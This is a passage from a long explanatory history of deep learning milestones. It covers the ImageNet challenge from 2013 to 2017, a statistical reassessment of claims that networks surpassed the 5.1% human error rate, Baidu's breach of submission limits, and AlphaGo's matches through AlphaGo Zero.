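Other researchers switched to convolutional networks almost at once. In 2013 the number of teams rose to 24, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. The winner, Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks, which it had designed with the help of a technique for visualising what each layer detects.

The two best entries of 2014 both used many more layers than AlexNet's eight. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, describe the runner-up, known as VGG after their research group at Oxford. They used only 3 × 3 filters. Two such layers in a row cover a 5 × 5 area of the picture, and three cover 7 × 7. If every layer takes in and puts out C maps, three 3 × 3 layers need 27C² weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer needs 49C². The three layers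 can also represent more complicated patterns, because they apply the replace-with-zero rule three times instead of once. Accuracy improved significantly as the networks grew to between 16 and 19 layers. Simonyan and Zisserman also released their two best models for others to use.

Google's winning entry, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers and was designed to use computing power more efficiently. Its building block, the Inception module, applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side to detect patterns of different sizes, then stacks the resulting maps together. Large filters require many multiplications when there are many maps, so the module first uses 1 × 1 filters to condense them into fewer maps. In GoogLeNet's first module, applying 32 filters of 5 × 5 directly to 192 maps would take 153,600 multiplications at each position. Condensing the 192 maps to 16 first reduces the total to 15,872,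 about a tenth as many.

GoogLeNet had only a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet, according to Szegedy and colleagues. The review *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Microorganism Image Analysis* (2021) lists 138 and 144 million for VGG's two versions, more than twice AlexNet's number. Yet GoogLeNet and VGG finished within 0.7 points of each other. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain the progress since 2012, and greater depth, which both had, is a better candidate. Szegedy and colleagues derived GoogLeNet's design from a theory about how to arrange connections in a network, but they cautioned that its success did not prove the theory right. Their contest entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, so the 6.7% error rate was not achieved by a single GoogLeNet.

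### What the shared test contributed

The test set had 100,000 images, so the random choice of photographs could hardly have affected who won. Russakovsky and colleagues checked this by resampling the test images thousands of times and recalculating each team's error rate. The 99.9% confidence interval for 2014 was 6.4% to 6.9% for GoogLeNet and 7.1% to 7.6% for VGG. The next two teams, a Microsoft group and an independent developer, had error rates of 8.06% and 8.11%, a difference too small to show which was better.

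Hidden labels also limited how much teams could gain by trying many versions of a program and keeping the luckiest. At an error rate near 7%, the standard error on 100,000 images is about 0.08 percentage points. If a team submitted two equally good versions every week for a year, the best of the 104 would look only about 0.2 points better than it was. A team that used each score to design its next entry could gain more, but the winning error was falling by about five points a year, so such luck can explain very little of the fall.

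Because everyone used the same test, researchers could also separate the effect of better methods from that of more data. In the challenge's object detection task, programs had to find and outline every object from 200 categories, and a higher score was better. A University of Amsterdam program scored 22.6 in 2013. Trained on the larger 2014 set, the same program scored 26.3, so the extra data added 3.7 points. The team's improved program, trained on the same set, scored 32.0, so better methods added another 5.7.

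But the breakthrough required more than a hidden test. PASCAL VOC had also kept its test labels from competitors, but it had no training set large enough for a network like AlexNet. ImageNet's greatest contribution was probably its training data, while the contest made the results hard to dispute. A ten-point lead on a test that nobody could have tuned for persuaded most competitors to change their methods within a year. Programs could still exploit quirks of the dataset, such as the pickelhaube labels, even though the test labels were secret.

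### Criticisms of the challenge

Some critics thought the test too easy because its objects tended to be large and in the middle of the picture. In response, Russakovsky and colleagues reported that the average object took up 36% of the picture, compared with 24% in PASCAL VOC, but that the 537 ImageNet categories with the smallest objects also averaged 24%. Across categories, object size was only weakly correlated (0.14) with how accurately programs named the object. This answers the criticism well for the naming task, but less well for tasks in which programs also had to locate the object, where the correlation was about 0.4. Some categories were easy, and for 121 of the 1,000, at least one entry between 2012 and 2014 named every test image correctly. In the hardest category, the best entry named only 59% correctly.

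Others complained about wrong labels. The organisers examined 1,500 test images and found five mistakes, or 0.3%, a much lower rate than later researchers reported. They acknowledged that workers without special knowledge confused similar species, but said they could not have afforded experts for so many images.

Some people also complained about the rule that teams could train only on the images provided. In 2014 the organisers added a separate competition for entries that used outside data. Its winner had an error rate of 11.4%, far behind GoogLeNet, but the strongest teams had not entered it. The rule's effect is easier to judge from teams that submitted both kinds of entry. Extra data lowered SuperVision's error by 1.1 percentage points in 2012 and Clarifai's by half a point in 2013, much less than the improvement from one year's winner to the next.

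## The 5.1% human error rate and the claim of 2015

When GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 6.7%, the organisers had no human score to compare it with. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory behind the challenge, took the test himself and got 5.1% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues published the figure in September 2014. Five months later a Microsoft team reported a network with an error of 4.94%.

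### How Karpathy measured human error

The organisers could not take a human score from the answer key, because the workers who made it never had to choose among the 1,000 labels. Karpathy therefore built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the full list of categories, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. Similar categories, such as motor vehicles, were grouped together. The person taking the test could scroll through the list or search it before clicking on five labels.

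In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) describes several failed attempts to get a good human score from other people. Friends in the laboratory tried the labelling page, and even those who had worked on the challenge found the task extremely hard. He considered using online workers or paid students, then gathered the laboratory's experts for a long labelling session. He also used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 categories, but people still missed the right one and had error rates as high as 13% to 15%. Karpathy concluded that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to do the training himself.

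He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images. This took some 25 hours, at about one image a minute. He recognised many pictures at once, but identifying a breed of dog or a kind of bird or monkey could take him several minutes. He missed 76 of the 1,500, or 5.1%. GoogLeNet missed 102 of the same images, or 6.8%.

A second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258. This person missed 31 (12.0%), while GoogLeNet missed 15. In nearly half of their misses, the annotator had not noticed that the correct label was on the list. More practice would probably have helped, though with only two people we cannot separate the effect of practice from a difference in ability.

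GoogLeNet had therefore done worse than one trained person and better than another. Neither result looks like luck. Russakovsky and colleagues compared Karpathy's error rate with GoogLeNet's as if the two had labelled separate sets of photographs, and found that if they were equally good, Karpathy would have had so large a lead only 2.2% of the time. Since both labelled the same photographs, a more sensitive test uses only the 118 that exactly one of them got right. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46, a lead he would have had only about 1% of the time if they were equally good. For the second annotator, the split was 24 to 8 in GoogLeNet's favour, which would be even less likely by chance. Anyone who took the second annotator as the standard could have announced in 2014 that a machine had passed human performance on ImageNet.

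The two annotators had 204 photographs in common. Both were right on 174, only Karpathy on 19, only the second annotator on six, and neither on five. Russakovsky and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if either person had it right, which gave an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. This figure understates human error, because two annotators with five guesses each can name up to ten labels between them, while a real pair would have to settle on five without knowing which of them was right. The sample is also small, and five errors in 204 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5.6%. Karpathy missed 11 of these photographs and GoogLeNet missed ten, so his lead over the machine disappeared in this smaller sample.

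### What Karpathy and GoogLeNet got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors on the 1,500 photographs by hand and estimated how many had each cause.

| Cause of error | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Did not know the label was an option | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
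| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered by a colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract image | 0 | 6 |

The table leaves out about five photographs with wrong labels, which hurt both scores about equally, and some rarer causes such as extreme close-ups.

Most of Karpathy's errors came from a lack of knowledge. He could see the dog clearly but did not know its breed, or he recognised an object without remembering that ImageNet had a category for it. The 13 example pictures that the list displayed for each category could also mislead. If every example of a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, had a black coat, an annotator might wrongly rule out a brown one. The networks had about 1,300 training pictures per category, a hundred times as many.

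GoogLeNet failed on pictures that people find easy. It missed an ant on a stem and a quill in someone's hand, even when nothing else in the photograph could have been the answer. A person can infer a quill from a few feathers near a hand. GoogLeNet also had trouble with plush toys, sketches and a shadow of a child on a swing. Its error rate was within two points of Karpathy's, but their weaknesses were largely different, so a test with fewer dogs and more toys could have changed the gap considerably.

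They missed 30 of the same photographs, compared with about five expected if their errors had been unrelated. Some pictures were evidently hard for both, and a few of those had a wrong label or so many objects that no good answer existed.

Russakovsky and colleagues expected that experts on animal species could avoid many of the human errors, and that more practice would remove others. They also predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best networks.

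### How the Microsoft network reached 4.94%

He and colleagues at Microsoft Research changed two parts of the standard network. The first was the rule that AlexNet and its successors applied to the totals from each filter, which replaced every negative total with zero. The new rule multiplies a negative total y by a number a:

f(y) = y if y is positive, and f(y) = a × y otherwise

He and colleagues named this rule PReLU, for "parametric rectified linear unit". The network learns a during training, along with its weights. If a is 0, the rule is the same as the old one. Training starts with a at 0.25, which turns a total of −2 into −0.5, so later layers still receive some information from negative totals. Each map has its own a, which barely increases the number of parameters. In a comparison on one large network, PReLU reduced the top-5 error on the validation images from 6.51% to 6.28%.

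The second change was to the random weights that training starts with. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so the numbers can grow or shrink from layer to layer. If each layer halves them, 22 layers shrink them by a factor of about four million, and the network stops learning. Kaiming He and his colleagues calculated that the numbers stay roughly the same size if the starting weights have a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs in each sum. A 3 × 3 filter over 256 maps has 2,304 inputs, so the right standard deviation is about 0.029. Earlier networks often used a fixed 0.01, which would make the numbers about three times smaller at every such layer.

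A 30-layer network learned normally with the new starting weights but stalled with weights set by an older formula. The 30-layer network was less accurate than one with 14 layers, so the team made its best networks wider, with more filters in each layer. Widening a 22-layer network reduced its error on the validation images from 6.27% to 5.71%.

That was the team's best single network, and it still did worse than Karpathy. The 4.94% on the test images came from averaging the predictions of six networks, whereas Karpathy had worked alone. Combining networks is a legitimate way to build a classifier, and several earlier winners had done it, but comparing six networks with one person doesn't show how well six people would do by pooling their answers. The 2.4% figure suggests that a group could do much better than Karpathy, but it is based on only two people and an unrealistic way of combining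 their answers.

### A lead of two photographs

In a random set of 1,500 photographs, a network with an error rate of 4.94% would miss about 74, while Karpathy missed 76. That difference of about two is smaller than the number of wrong labels in the sample, which was about five.

The standard error of Karpathy's rate is √(0.051 × 0.949/1,500), or 0.57 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The network labelled all 100,000 test images, so its rate has a standard error of only 0.07 points. The published figures give the network a lead of 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 points worse than Karpathy to 1.3 points better. If the two were equally good on photographs of this kind, the network would have come out at least this far ahead about 40% of the time.

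We can also work out how many photographs Karpathy would have had to label. Suppose that his true error rate was 5.1% and the network's was exactly 4.94%, and that we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of photographs is then

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.0494 and p₁ is 0.051. The result is about 145,000. At one a minute, that is some 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the test set has only 100,000 images. Labelling all of those would show who did better on exactly those pictures, but it would probably not settle who would do better on new ones. Even 145,000 is a little optimistic, since 76 errors in 1,500 is really 5.07%. The lead is then only 0.13 points, and the number needed rises to about 230,000.

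The analysis so far covers only Karpathy. The two annotators' error rates differed by 6.9 percentage points, more than 40 times the network's lead over Karpathy, so the choice of person mattered far more than the choice of photographs. In 2020, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* compared networks with five trained people.

### What the claim meant

The title of He and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". They explain that the human error rate came from one well-trained annotator and a sample of 1,500 images, but they also write that, to their knowledge, no earlier published result had beaten people on this challenge. Their network's error rate of 4.94% was lower than the reported human rate of 5.1%, but these figures cannot establish whether the network was really better than the annotator, Karpathy.

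He and colleagues did warn against general conclusions about machine and human vision, and their examples fit the pattern of GoogLeNet's errors. Their network could identify a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper, where most people would see only a dog and a flower. It made no errors on the test images in 113 of the 1,000 categories. But it got 38% of the "spotlight" photographs wrong, and He and colleagues noted that it still made mistakes where people could rely on context or general knowledge.

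News reports were less careful. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) gave 5.1% as the error rate of "humans" and concluded that the latest systems were better than people at image recognition, although the figure came from one annotator on one test.

Karpathy responded on 14 February 2015 in an update to his post. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote, because people can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise. He described 5.1% as one point on a curve, with another at up to 15% for his colleagues, who had little training or patience. He thought that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, and that 2% was an optimistic lower limit.

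The error counts make these estimates plausible. Without the 18 errors from overlooked categories and the four from too few examples, Karpathy would have missed 54 photographs, or 3.6%. Removing the 28 confusions of breeds and species as well would leave 26, or 1.7%. However, nobody had measured such a group, and experts might have made new mistakes.

Karpathy's curve also suggests that the date when machines passed people depends on how practised the people were. Clarifai's winning error of 11.7% in 2013 was already below the 13% to 15% of his less practised colleagues. A network with an error of 4.94% was about level with Karpathy and would probably have lost to the group of experts he imagined.

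### Google's result and the Baidu case

Google reported a lower error on 11 February 2015, five days after Microsoft. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy describe the technique they developed, batch normalisation, in *Batch Normalization* (2015). During training, the program takes the totals in each map over the current batch of pictures, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The network then rescales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. This keeps the inputs to each layer on a steady scale, so training can take much larger steps without breaking down. With some further changes to the training, a version of Google's Inception network reached its former accuracy in 2.1 million steps instead of 31 million. Averaging six such networks gave an error of 4.82%, and Ioffe and Szegedy, too, compared it with the human figure.

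In May the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) also wrote in *Deep Image* that they had exceeded human performance, and they likened progress in image recognition to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. They had built a supercomputer with 144 graphics processors to train larger networks on larger pictures. They also altered the training pictures much more heavily than Krizhevsky and colleagues had, for instance by darkening the edges or imitating lens distortion.

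The organisers then discovered that Baidu's team had broken the limit of two submissions a week to the scoring server. According to their notice (ImageNet, 2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rules allowed about 48. The team had made more than 40 of these within five days in March. The organisers announced that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams, and asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months.

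Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a mistake. Baidu held an inquiry, found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed that leader. Wu then denied cheating. Under the rule on the server's upload page, "you" could make no more than two submissions per week, and Wu took "you" to mean each person. He argued that the paper's five authors could therefore have made about 260 submissions. But five authors did not need 30 accounts, and even on Wu's reading the team could make only ten submissions a week, a limit he admitted to AIwire that it had exceeded twice.

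The benefit of the extra submissions is harder to measure. Picking the luckiest of 200 equally good versions would have made the program look about 0.18 points better than it was, compared with 0.15 points for the 48 versions the rules allowed. The organisers also warned that a team could use the test scores to decide what to try next. That could have helped much more, but nobody can calculate the effect from the published scores. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, small enough for such effects to matter.

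Even if we take the 4.58% at face value, the half-point lead over Karpathy was also too small to be meaningful, since it was less than one standard error of his score. Baidu's team broke the rules of a contest in which tenths of a point counted as records, but the human score that all three companies cited was uncertain by more than a point in either direction.

### ResNet and the last challenges

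The first result clearly better than Karpathy's came at the end of 2015, from the same four Microsoft researchers who had made the claim in February. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) explained why very deep networks had performed worse than expected. A plain network with 34 layers had a top-1 error of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for one with 18 layers. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. In principle the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed the numbers through its extra layers unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

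Their remedy was to make passing the numbers on unchanged the easy option. In a residual network, or ResNet, a shortcut carries the input x around each small group of layers and adds it to what those layers compute:

output = F(x) + x

If the layers work best by leaving their input unchanged, they only have to learn to make F(x) zero. The shortcuts add no weights. With them, the 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.0%, almost three points lower than an 18-layer network with the same shortcuts. Deeper networks did better still. A single 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, lower than Karpathy's rate. A group of six networks won the 2015 challenge with a top-5 error of 3.57% on the test images.

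The organisers' slides, ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017), give the winning errors for the next two years. The table's last column shows the 95% interval for each system's lead over Karpathy's unrounded 5.07%, in percentage points.

| System | Top-5 error | Lead over Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2015 | 4.94% | −1.0 to +1.2 |
| Google, February 2015 | 4.82% | −0.9 to +1.4 |
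| ResNet, 2015 winner | 3.57% | +0.4 to +2.6 |
| 2016 winner | 3.0% | +1.0 to +3.2 |
| 2017 winner | 2.25% | +1.7 to +3.9 |

By the end of 2015, chance in the selection of photographs could no longer explain the machine's lead over Karpathy. The 2016 winner's error rate was about what he had guessed for a group of dedicated experts. In 2017, the four best teams that used only the data provided all had error rates below 3%, and the winner, a team from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford, came close to his optimistic limit of 2%.

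The 2017 competition was the last. The organisers marked the end with a workshop on open questions in computer vision, announced in ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), and handed the tasks over to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The test could still rank the leading programs, since the top two teams of 2017 were 0.23 points apart, more than three times the standard error of the difference.

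## AlphaGo's matches against professionals, 2015 to 2017

While the ImageNet teams were competing over tenths of a percentage point, DeepMind was using the same kind of network to play Go. Its program, AlphaGo, processes the board as a 19 × 19 image, using convolutional layers much like AlexNet's. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Stronger versions beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, won 60 online games in a row around New Year 2017, and beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

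### The policy network and the value network

Earlier Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, but they searched too many bad moves and their playouts often gave inaccurate evaluations of a position. AlphaGo therefore uses a policy network to suggest which moves to search and a value network to estimate who is winning.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human players. The training data were 28.4 million positions from strong amateurs' games on an online Go server, each paired with the move the player chose. The network was trained as AlexNet was, with legal moves in place of the 1,000 labels, so each step raised the probability of the human move. On positions not used in training, the most accurate version's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

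DeepMind did not use the more accurate version in the matches because it was too slow. Without search, it won 69% of its games against the network AlphaGo used, which was 55.4% accurate. But it took 55 milliseconds to process a position, more than ten times as long as the other network, and when both networks guided a search, it won only 5% of the games.

DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network by self-play. In one day, the copy played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, picked at random so that it would not learn to beat only the latest one. After each batch of games, training made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 playouts per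 move.

The value network rates a position from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. DeepMind first tried to train it on the human games, but it overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results of games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. After training on these, the value network had almost the same error on the training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

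### How the search chooses a move

As in earlier programs, each round of AlphaGo's search follows the most promising moves through a growing tree. The difference is that the score of a move now depends on the policy network:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached so far through the move. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan.

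Suppose N is 100. Move A has a P of 30%, and its average is 0.20 after 59 tries. Move B has a P of 5%, and its average is 0.10 after four tries. A scores 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 and B scores 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, so the search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.10, three more tries lower its score to 0.42 and the search goes back to A. A third move with a P of one in 10,000 and no tries would score 0.005, so the search would not try it for a long time.

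AlphaGo evaluates each new position it reaches in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and a very simple policy plays the game to the end. This simple policy matches the human move only 24% of the time, but it needs two microseconds per move, while the policy network needs about three milliseconds. AlphaGo averages the two evaluations and updates Q for every move along the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often, because a few lucky evaluations can distort a move's average more easily than its number of tries.

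The network trained to imitate human moves guided AlphaGo's search better than the network improved by self-play, even though the latter was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a wider range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best move. Human games therefore still determined which moves AlphaGo searched first, and self-play mainly supplied the games used to train the value network.

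AlphaGo's selective search examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had forecast the date correctly in 2007, but he had wrongly expected the program to rely on brute force.

### Results against other programs

With five seconds per move, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A few years earlier, those two programs had needed four stones to beat professionals. A version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines won all its games against other programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

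| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

DeepMind also tested what each part of the program contributed. Without the value network, the rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416, and without the playouts it fell to 2,177. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1,517.

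The gaps between programs in the table are based on hundreds of games. The comparison with people is much less certain, because DeepMind set the scale using Fan's rating among human players, and he played only ten games against the programs, all of them against AlphaGo.

### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan, a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9 dan, had won the last three European championships. He and AlphaGo played two games a day in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, one formal and one informal. Both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. Fan chose the time limits. In the formal games, each side had an hour, then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player who took longer than 30 seconds over a move in overtime used up a period, and a player who used up all three lost on time. The informal games started in overtime. White received 7.5 points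 for moving second.

AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. The combined score of 8–2 agrees well with AlphaGo's rating lead of 232 points, which predicts about eight wins in ten, but this agreement is not independent evidence because the ratings already included these ten games.

In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, reports that AlphaGo was badly placed in the third game after giving away a large corner. Fan then made a catastrophic overplay, and was so upset that he went for a walk to compose himself. Fan thought longer time limits would have helped him, especially as AlphaGo moved quickly and left him less time to think during its turns. Yet both of his wins came in the five informal games, which were faster. If the time limits made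 no difference, both wins would have fallen among those five games 22% of the time, so the results are weak evidence either way.

DeepMind kept the match secret until it published its paper in January 2016. Manning's report includes comments by the Korean professional Hajin Lee and ends with doubt about whether AlphaGo was strong enough to play the world's best players.

### Lee Sedol, March 2016

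Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent than Fan. He held the top rank of 9 dan and had won 18 international titles, the second-highest total in history, though Ke Jie had been the top-ranked player since late 2014. Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, expected Lee to win. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) recalls that he also expected to win easily and thought the match was a casual experiment.

These forecasts were reasonable for the AlphaGo that had played Fan, but the program had changed substantially in the five months since. DeepMind had made both networks larger and trained them for longer. It now trained the value network on games played by the whole program, including its search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. AlphaGo also ran on Google's own chips, called TPUs, which processed positions faster. Lee could study the games against Fan, but nobody outside DeepMind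 knew how much stronger AlphaGo had become.

The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, for a prize of a million dollars. Each side had two hours, then three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Lee won the fourth game and AlphaGo won the other four. All five games ended in resignation.

### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, which is higher than usual and leaves the opponent a good deal of territory along the edge. Most professionals would not have considered the move. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentator, called it creative and unique.

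Hassabis sees move 37 as a sign that AlphaGo could go beyond imitating experts and find new strategies. People rarely play such a move, so AlphaGo is very unlikely to have chosen it by imitation alone. It could choose the move because, in its search formula, the policy network's probability only affects how soon and how often the search tries a move, and good evaluations can outweigh a low probability.

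It is less clear how much the move contributed to the win. Hassabis says the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. But An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Measuring the move's value would require playing many games from that position, with and without it. Hassabis thinks the move fell short of true invention, which would mean creating a game as deep as Go.

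Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the opposite effect on opinions of the program. He had taken territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, and commentators had begun to think he would lose. Then he wedged a stone into the centre. Gu Li, another 9-dan professional, had not foreseen the move and called it "divine". AlphaGo answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. By move 87 the estimate had fallen sharply, and AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves. It resigned after move 180.

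Observers took the game as proof that AlphaGo had blind spots. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, blamed a known weakness of tree search, which can neglect an important line of play because it looks unlikely. That would fit the formula, in which a move with a P of one in 10,000 is barely explored. The explanation is plausible, but no analysis of what the program had computed was available when Ormerod gave it.

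AlphaGo also made a serious mistake early in the fifth game. Redmond suspected that it had missed a capturing sequence called the tombstone squeeze, which players learn to recognise but which is long and difficult to calculate from scratch. If he was right, the mistake was like GoogLeNet's failure to see a quill in someone's hand, because both systems missed something that trained or even ordinary people find easy. AlphaGo recovered and won, so the result alone does not show the weakness.

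### Five games and sixty

The 4–1 score is limited evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee. If they had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time (6 in 32).

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval does not work for so few games. It gives 80% plus or minus 35 points, which extends above 100%. A better method finds the lowest and highest chances of winning each game that are compatible with the score. If AlphaGo's chance was p, it would win four or more of the five games with probability 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. This equals 2.5% when p is about 28%, so a lower p would make such a good score very unlikely. It would win four or fewer with probability 1 − p⁵, which equals 2.5% when p is about 99.5%. The interval therefore runs from 28% to 99.5%, which means AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to 920 points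 stronger.

Much stronger evidence came nine months later. On 29 December 2016 a new version of AlphaGo began playing professionals anonymously on an Asian Go server, under the name Magister and soon after as Master. It played about ten games a day, later moved to a second server, and by 4 January had won 60 games and lost none. DeepMind revealed the player's identity after the 59th win.

A program with a 94% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about 2.5% of the time, so Master's chance of winning each game was probably above 94%. That corresponds to a rating lead of at least 480 points.

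The online games had three drawbacks as a test. They were very fast, nearly all with overtime periods of 20 or 30 seconds. The opponents also varied in strength, so 94% applies only to the average game. If we count only the 33 games against 9-dan players, the lower limit falls to 89%, which is still a large advantage. Finally, people may not try their hardest in an online game against a stranger, but Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat Master, and nobody collected it.

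DeepMind addressed the time limits in May 2017, when Master played Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen with three hours per side, followed by five overtime periods of 60 seconds each. Master won 3–0. It also beat a team of five world champions, who discussed every move and so could catch what one player might miss.

| Opponent | Date | AlphaGo's score | 95% interval for its winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
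| Fan Hui, formal games | October 2015 | 5–0 | 48% to 100% |
| Fan Hui, all games | October 2015 | 8–2 | 44% to 97% |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 | 28% to 99% |
| Online professionals | December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 | 94% to 100% |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 | 29% to 100% |

On its own, the match against Ke is weaker evidence of who was stronger than the match against Fan. But Ke had also lost three of the online games, and six wins in six games put Master's probability of beating him above 54%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, even counting only the games against the world's best player.

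Master won the first game in Wuzhen by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. The close score therefore does not show that Ke nearly won. A much stronger player can win by a small margin, and only more games can show the difference in strength.

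The online series showed that a program could beat the best professionals almost every time. Because Master was considerably stronger than the version that beat Lee, the series did not show how strong that earlier version had been. DeepMind said that Master was three handicap stones stronger in games between the two programs. The only evidence of how the March 2016 version performed against people is still its five games with Lee.

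### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In October 2017, five months after the match with Ke, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version that had learned Go without any human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules, a method of scoring, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board leaves a position equivalent. It started with random weights and random moves.

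AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search. A single network gives both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win, and there are no playouts. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 rounds of search. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 20%, but 800 of the rounds went through it. The search, which has looked ahead, favours the move much more than the network did. Training therefore pulls the network's 20% towards 50%. It also pulls the estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. In full, training tries to minimise

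loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result, +1 or −1, and v is the network's estimate of it. The sum runs over all the moves, where p is the network's probability for a move and π is the share of the search that went to it. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets in turn.

The program also had to avoid replacing a good network with a worse one that had won by chance. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. For 400 games between equal players, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a new network had to score more than two standard errors above 50%.

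After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, while its opponent used 48. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11.

The lack of human games does not fully explain the 100–0 result, because the network had also improved. The new network was a ResNet, the design that won the 2015 ImageNet challenge. In a separate test, this design added more than 600 rating points to AlphaGo, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and training method but started from human games. However, it also used playouts and hand-made descriptions of the board, so the 89–11 score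 does not isolate the effect of the human games either. The results do show that a program can become stronger than any earlier one without human games.

AlphaGo Zero's reported games were all against other programs. We can infer that it was better than people because it beat Master, which had beaten them, but this assumes that the strength of all these players can be measured on one scale. Silver and colleagues note that ratings become unrealistically high when based only on games between versions of the same program. They therefore included AlphaGo's earlier matches against Fan and Lee when they calculated AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185, though those few games gave little evidence of how the ratings of programs compared with those of people.

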